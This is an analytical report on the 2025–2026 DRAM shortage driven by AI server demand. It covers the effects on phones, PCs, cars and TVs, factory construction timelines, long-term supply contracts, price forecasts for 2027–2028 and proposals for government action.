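These figures allow a rough check on the elasticity. If phone makers sell 20% fewer phones with 10% more memory in each, they use 12% less memory in total (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). With prices about five times as high, this implies an elasticity of 0.08, within the range of 0.05 to 0.1 used above. The estimate combines one quarter's shipments with a full-year average of memory per phone, and the elasticity would be higher if phones would otherwise have used more memory than in 2025. Still, it suggests that even buyers in serious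 trouble cut their memory use by far less than the price rose.

Many phone makers had committed at the end of 2025 to buy a certain amount of memory, but their purchases fell so much that TrendForce doubted all of them could still use it. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast that phone companies would raise retail prices and sell fewer phones as a result. Weak phone sales didn't bring LPDDR prices down, because memory makers gave AI products priority when allocating capacity.

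### PCs, graphics cards and consoles

Higher memory prices took longer to reach PC buyers. In November 2025 the laptop maker ASUS had about four months of components and finished products in stock, so it could sell machines with cheaper memory well into 2026. By July, stocks of older parts were running out across the industry, and TrendForce expected retail prices to rise for all kinds of notebooks. Evertiq reported in October that PC brands also saved money by putting smaller solid-state drives in mainstream models.

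Memory orders did not fall as much as PC sales. PC makers kept buying heavily in October because they expected even less supply in 2027. Their fear was reasonable, since memory makers were moving more capacity to servers, but their orders also kept prices high.

People who build their own PCs had no contracts or large stockpiles to protect them. Crucial had sold memory to them for three decades. The average selling price at Falcon Northwest, which builds expensive gaming PCs to order, rose by $1,500 during 2025, to about $8,000. Customers in Tokyo turned to second-hand shops because of the shortage. Caramon, a California company that sells memory chips taken from old data-centre servers, increased its monthly sales from about $500,000 to between $800,000 and $900,000 in late 2025.

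OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman complained on a podcast in the autumn of 2026 that PCs hold a large part of the scarce memory supply, which he called "quite terrible", according to TechRadar. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context. The remark accurately describes the competition for memory, since a laptop's memory is idle for much of the day, while a cloud company can use memory around the clock and pay more for it.

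The price of graphics memory rose along with that of other DRAM, even though demand for it was weak. TrendForce reported in July that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card, had not created the expected demand for GDDR7, and that lower notebook sales had reduced demand for GDDR6. Graphics memory stayed scarce because manufacturers moved production to other kinds of DRAM.

Game consoles are vulnerable to rising memory prices because one design stays on sale for years, often at a low profit. In February 2026, people familiar with Sony's plans told Bloomberg that the company was considering delaying the next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029. Nintendo was considering a higher price for the Switch 2. Both plans were still under discussion, so they are weaker evidence of the shortage's effects than the fall in phone and PC shipments.

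### Cars, televisions and older memory

Carmakers have more to lose from a missing chip than from an expensive one. Memory is such a tiny part of a car's cost that a fivefold rise in its price hardly affects the price of the car, but the car can't leave the factory without it. During the pandemic, shortages of cheap chips stopped production at Ford and Volkswagen. In February 2026, Counterpoint saw signs of panic buying in the car industry. According to TrendForce, demand from carmakers was still relatively strong in July, while demand from makers of televisions and set-top boxes was weak.

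Television makers couldn't afford price increases as easily as carmakers could, and they lacked the cloud companies' long-term agreements. They also depend on older kinds of DRAM, which the big three were abandoning. TrendForce expected the price of this consumer memory to rise more than that of any other kind in the third quarter of 2026, because suppliers had cut output so much. Samsung had planned to end production of one type of DDR4 in 2025, but two people told Reuters that it had decided to continue.

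The shortage was very profitable for the smaller Taiwanese companies that still make these chips. Nanya's quarterly revenue rose from $970 million at the end of 2025 to nearly $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Winbond's rose from $297 million to almost $1.5 billion. In the last quarter of 2025, Nanya's operating margin rose from 6% to 39.1%, according to TrendForce. Taiwanese companies were adding DDR4 capacity, but by July 2026 this had not made up for what the larger makers had withdrawn.

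## When new supply can arrive

A memory maker can make more DRAM by converting a production line to a denser process node, adding machines to an existing cleanroom, or building a new factory. Howard, a memory market analyst at TechInsights, says equipment deliveries, line conversions and new factories all take years.

### Why more money doesn't bring memory sooner

A denser node raises output without extra floor space. Moving 40% of a factory's wafers to a node with 30% more bits per wafer, such as Micron's 1-gamma, would raise the factory's bit output by 12%. But a line makes little or nothing while engineers replace its machines. If it loses three months of output, it needs ten months at the higher rate to make up the loss (3 ÷ 0.3), and longer if yields start low.

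Installing machines in an existing cleanroom is faster than building a new one, but a memory maker needs empty floor space and has to wait for the machines to arrive. SK Hynix is taking this approach at its M15X factory.

A new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. 快科技's *SK海力士砸54万亿韩元新建两座晶圆厂* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's board approved Y2, its second factory at Yongin, in August 2026, with construction to start in July 2027 and the first cleanroom to open in June 2029. SK Hynix will then install machines in stages and keep investing until October 2031. Y2 will probably add little memory before 2030.

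TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to generate about $300 billion in free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, enough for 15 to 20 factories at $15 billion to $20 billion each. The main limits are cleanroom space and long waits for equipment, TrendForce said at a Goldman Sachs webinar on 27 October, and it saw no effective increase in DRAM capacity before 2028, according to 许. A maker needs both the space and the equipment to add capacity. SK Hynix's first Yongin cleanroom opens in February 2027, but TrendForce expects equipment supply to improve only from the second half of that year. Wafers then take months to process, so most of the benefit comes in 2028.

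### What the makers are building

TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix each to add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027. Their combined increase would equal 7% to 9% of the 2.25 million wafers a month that the industry processed in 2025. Most, and perhaps all, of Samsung's increase will go to HBM, since TrendForce expects the company's HBM lines to grow by 100,000 wafers a month.

| Project | Maker | Expected date | Purpose |
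|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | Full capacity by end of 2026 | Mainly HBM4 |
| Yongin Y1 | SK Hynix | First cleanroom February 2027 | DRAM |
| P5 Fab 1 | Samsung | July 2027 | Memory |
| Two Idaho factories | Micron | 2027 at the earliest | Memory |
| P5 Fab 2 and Yongin | Samsung | 2029 | Memory |
| Onyang | Samsung | May 2029 | HBM packaging |
| Yongin Y2 | SK Hynix | First cleanroom June 2029 | DRAM, mainly HBM |

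The Samsung factory dates come from Digital Citizen's *Commodity DRAM Supply Could Fall Sharply in 2027 as HBM Demand Expands*. The article also gives a start date for Y2 in the second half of 2028, but the board's later plan makes that unlikely.

SK Hynix is building the first Yongin factory with three stacked production floors, according to *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026). The company plans four factories there and has moved the completion date from 2045 to 2033. But it warned in June that faster construction would not meet the demand it projects from AI, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). TrendForce has relayed reports that SK Hynix wants to double its DRAM capacity to a million wafers a month.

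Investment totals in the news are a poor guide to supply in 2027 or 2028. SK Hynix's 1,100 trillion won ($710 billion) investment covers three sites over several decades. The 54 trillion won it approved in August includes 19.1 trillion for a factory to make NAND flash, a different kind of memory from DRAM.

Samsung's 1.3 trillion won expansion at Onyang is for packaging, so it won't produce any DRAM dies. Samsung planned to break ground in October 2026, according to *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026). More packaging capacity lets Samsung finish more HBM stacks, so the expansion could draw wafers away from conventional DRAM.

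Micron has a US CHIPS Act award of more than $6 billion for its two Idaho factories and one in New York. According to CSIS, the company makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States, and public funding is meant to raise that share to 10% over the next decade.

The Bank of Korea estimates that more than 600,000 wafers a month of new capacity, about 27% of world output in 2025, will arrive from 2028. If HBM took 30% of the new wafers, conventional DRAM would gain 420,000 a month, about as many as the big three's HBM lines handled in 2026. The effect on prices depends on how much of the new capacity arrives in 2028 and how much later.

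### CXMT and the limits on Chinese supply

China's CXMT is expanding too. Kang Kyung-soo, an analyst at Counterpoint, expects new capacity at CXMT and Samsung to take full effect in 2028, a year after the first new output from SK Hynix and Micron, according to 황 (2026), in *[아이포럼 2026]"2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*.

US rules limit what CXMT can make and who will buy it. An export rule requires licences for equipment and other goods used in advanced chip production, which makes it harder for CXMT to move to finer nodes. CXMT is also on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it links to China's military. The Pentagon removed the company in February 2026 without explanation and then put it back. A listing restricts defence purchases and makes other American buyers cautious.

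CXMT is trying to raise density with the machines it can get. A cell in today's DRAM takes up about 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature the factory can print. CXMT is working on a 4F² cell with an upright transistor, which could fit up to 50% more cells (6 ÷ 4) into the same area without finer printing. Micron's technology chief said in October that the company had studied 4F² for 20 years and found no workable way to keep shrinking it, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Micron is a competitor, but 4F² is still unproven in mass production, so it is safer to assume that CXMT's growth up to 2028 will come from more wafers.

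### Selling memory before the factory exists

Large customers have already reserved much of the new supply. Samsung had sold about 80% of its planned 2027 memory output by October, according to EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026). The brokerage KB Securities estimated that five-year agreements covered 70% of Samsung's conventional DRAM and flash, and that customers had reserved all of its HBM. Micron had commitments for more than 75% of its 2027 output.

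SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts. If it also signs the deals it is negotiating, it will have sold nearly all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026). Some of that memory has to come from cleanrooms that were still under construction in 2026.

If a new factory opens late, buyers without a supply agreement bear most of the shortfall. Suppose a maker expects to produce 140 units in 2029 and promises 98 of them (70%), leaving 42 for everyone else. If a delay cuts output to 120 units and the maker keeps its promises, only 22 are left. The 14% drop in total output reduces supply for the remaining buyers by 48%.

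Those buyers include companies that build memory modules. Gerry Chen, general manager of Team Group, one such company, said in September that module makers had recently received supply notices from memory makers. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expects the imbalance to worsen as more large customers sign agreements. Apple was reportedly close to a multi-year DRAM deal with Samsung starting in 2027.

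Memory that a large buyer gives up doesn't necessarily reach a small one. In late 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut orders for server DRAM that their long-term contracts didn't cover, and North American cloud companies took it instead.

### The claim of a 70% fall

In July 2026, C.K. Chang, chief executive of the Taiwanese module maker Apacer, warned that memory makers might release only about 30% as much commodity DRAM in 2027 as in 2026. Digital Citizen reported this as a possible 70% fall in conventional DRAM supply.

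TrendForce's forecasts are incompatible with such a fall in production. TrendForce expects conventional DRAM's share of wafers to drop from 78% at the end of 2026 to 70% a year later. Digital Citizen itself cites projections that total wafer capacity will grow 12% a year and that about half of the increase will go to HBM.

| Case for 2027 | HBM's share of wafers at the end | Change in conventional wafers |
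|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's shares, no new wafers | 30% | −10% |
| TrendForce's shares, 12% more wafers | 30% | about 0% |
| 12% more wafers, half of them for HBM | 25% | +8% |
| What a 70% fall would require, with 12% more wafers | 79% | −70% |

Even if conventional DRAM gets no more wafers, its output should rise as makers move to denser nodes. Digital Citizen cites projections of 15% annual growth in output.

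Chang's warning makes more sense as a statement about what module makers can buy. In October, Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters because the makers were restricting shipments. Long-term agreements could reduce open-market supply by that much while total output grows. Suppose they covered 50 of 100 units of conventional output in 2026, and output grew by 15% in 2027. If they covered 70% of output in 2027, the uncommitted supply would fall from 50 units to 34.5, or by 31%. It would fall by about half if they covered 78%, and by 70% if they covered 87%.

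TrendForce put coverage at 60% to 70% in October, so a fall of about 30% is plausible for the open market, and 70% is possible for particular companies. Buyers who sign agreements also stop competing for uncommitted memory, so buyers without agreements may lose less on average than these figures suggest.

Digital Citizen's more serious warning is that demand may grow by 22% a year while the output of conventional DRAM grows by 15%. If the 22% covers only conventional DRAM, supply would fall almost 6% further behind demand in one year and 11% in two. If it also covers HBM, supply would fall only 3% to 4% further behind in a year, because 47% growth in HBM would raise the growth of total supply to about 18%. The 47% comes from the article's forecast that HBM shipments from Samsung and SK Hynix will grow from 30 billion to 44 billion "gigabytes". The unit must be gigabits, since 30 billion gigabytes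 is more than half of the world's yearly DRAM output.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasters agree that memory supply will be tight in 2027 and that new factories will add significant supply in 2028. They disagree mainly about how much memory AI companies will want by then.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly | Market grows in 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
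| TrendForce | 27 October | Prices rise | Prices rise until the first half of 2028 |
| Counterpoint | October and November | Prices steady by about mid-year | Prices fall 20–30% in 2028 |
| TrendForce | 27 November | Rises shrink, prices may be flat in the second half | Prices fall in 2028 |
| GF Securities | By 1 December | Prices peak | Prices halve in 2028 |
| Samsung and Micron | September and October | Shortage | Shortage through 2028 |

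TrendForce reversed its forecast for early 2028 within a month. On 18 November it expected DRAM prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A week later it cut its forecast for 2027 DRAM revenue to $1,153 billion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). On 27 November it forecast that prices would fall in 2028.

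第一财经 attributes the change to demand. Memory buyers were reviewing their plans because US policy might slow data centre construction, Nvidia might change how it finances smaller AI cloud companies, and international tensions affected who could obtain or rent advanced chips. TrendForce expects contract prices of all DRAM products to fall from the first quarter of 2028 if server growth slows, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, prices start to fall in the fourth quarter of 2027.

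Even in the lower forecast, 2027 revenue is 69% above 2026 revenue, although prices would barely rise in late 2027. Because prices were still much lower at the start of 2026, the average contract price for 2027 would be about 45% above the 2026 average, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's quarterly forecasts. Selling roughly 17% more memory would account for the rest of the revenue increase.

Counterpoint's case also depends on the cloud companies. Kang said they now put more than 80% of their operating cash flow into capital spending, compared with less than 50% in the past, and that Microsoft's share was 96%. He thinks growth in this spending could be close to zero in 2028. TrendForce's August forecast had it rising by 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% to 68%. Those figures would mean that spending on everything except memory falls by 9%:

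(1.5 × 32) ÷ 53 ≈ 0.91

Companies adding data centres are unlikely to spend less on buildings, power and processors combined. So either their total spending will rise by more than 50%, which would be difficult given Kang's cash flow figures, or memory will take a smaller share than TrendForce forecast in August.

In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*, Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% from 2026 to 2028, and has moved its timeline forward by more than six months. If capacity here means bits, whether supply meets demand in 2028 depends on a few percentage points of demand growth.

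| Growth in demand per year | Demand in 2028 (2026 = 100) | Supply growth in excess of demand growth by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 149 | 1% |
| 19% | 142 | 6% |
| 15% | 132 | 13% |

The 22% figure is from Digital Citizen's article, and the 19% is the research firm Omdia's forecast for DRAM and flash from 2025 to 2030. The surplus would first have to make up for the shortage left from 2026. The shortage would last through 2028 at 22%, but there would probably be too much memory at 15%.

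HBM's share of wafers could also determine how tight DRAM supply is in 2027. With 12% more wafers in total, conventional DRAM would get no more than before if HBM's share rose to 30%, but 8% more if HBM took only half of the increase. That difference is larger than the 4% gap GF Securities estimated for early 2026. Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow in 2027 because capacity will expand and demand patterns will shift (Chiang, 2026). That forecast fits better with a smaller HBM share than TrendForce expects.

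Memory makers are the most pessimistic about supply. SK Hynix's chief executive has warned of the industry's worst shortage ever and said demand would outpace supply by 2030 even with the new factories. The makers know their construction schedules best, but they gain when customers fear a long shortage and sign five-year agreements. Their forecasts are therefore better evidence about factory dates than about demand.

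### The risk of a glut

A rally in memory company shares stalled in July 2026 as investors began to worry about oversupply, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). The case for a glut has since strengthened. On 11 November, Morgan Stanley forecast that about 5 gigawatts of US data centres due in 2028, roughly 20% of the planned total, would slip to 2029. 半导体产业纵横 (2026) argues in *老黄回归，存储下跌，半导体的繁荣周期还有多久？* that such delays could push back memory orders just as the new factories open. TrendForce already expects a surplus of flash memory in 2027.

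HBM could make a glut worse, because when customers cancel HBM orders, the freed wafers can produce more bits of conventional DRAM than they would have of HBM. If HBM's share of wafers fell from 30% to 25%, conventional output would rise by about 7% (75 ÷ 70), at a time when cloud companies would probably be buying less server memory too. Some orders may also be duplicates, a risk Counterpoint sees in server memory, and customers can cancel those when supplies improve.

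Kang expects prices to return to normal, without a glut, as memory now reserved for servers goes back to phones and cars. Phone and PC makers have cut production and the amount of memory in some models, so they could buy a lot more DRAM at lower prices. But they would need time to redesign their products, and prices could fall sharply before they did.

Memory would still be expensive in 2028 under both forecasts. TrendForce's estimates put contract prices at the end of 2026 at about six times their level in the third quarter of 2025. If prices stayed there through 2027 and then fell by 20–30%, they would still be more than four times that 2025 level. GF Securities' base case is a fall from $16 a gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028, according to TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028*. The 2028 price is equivalent to $1 a gigabit, compared with 20 to 30 cents before the shortage.

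### Proposals for government action

Nine American industry associations wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about the shortage. They asked the government to support new memory capacity in the United States and allied countries, pursue trade deals that strengthen supply chains, and ensure that consumer companies get a share of existing output. They also asked it to reconsider how it spends CHIPS Act money and remove regulations that limit global supply. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who is concerned about carmakers, urged the Commerce Department to press the three memory makers to put American demand first.

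Reserving memory for consumer companies is the only one of these measures that could help them within months, but it would take that memory from other buyers. Subsidies for new factories can't do much before 2028, because cleanrooms and equipment are scarcer than money. The government could also encourage memory makers to partner with chip companies whose factories could switch to memory, but those factories would need DRAM equipment too.

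Apple wants permission to use Chinese memory in products that aren't sensitive. One proposal would limit sales of those products to China, which would reduce the security risk. CXMT's chips already have buyers, so Apple's purchases would mostly change who gets them. World supply would increase only if the additional orders led CXMT to expand faster. Carmakers would benefit less than Apple because they take a long time to test and approve a new supplier's chips.

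Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose both federal intervention and opening the market to Chinese makers. They argue that government action on prices or production could "distort" the market and worsen the shortage. A price cap could do this by encouraging customers to order more while giving makers less reason to expand. The argument is weaker against Chinese imports, which would add a competitor that the three companies have an obvious interest in keeping out.
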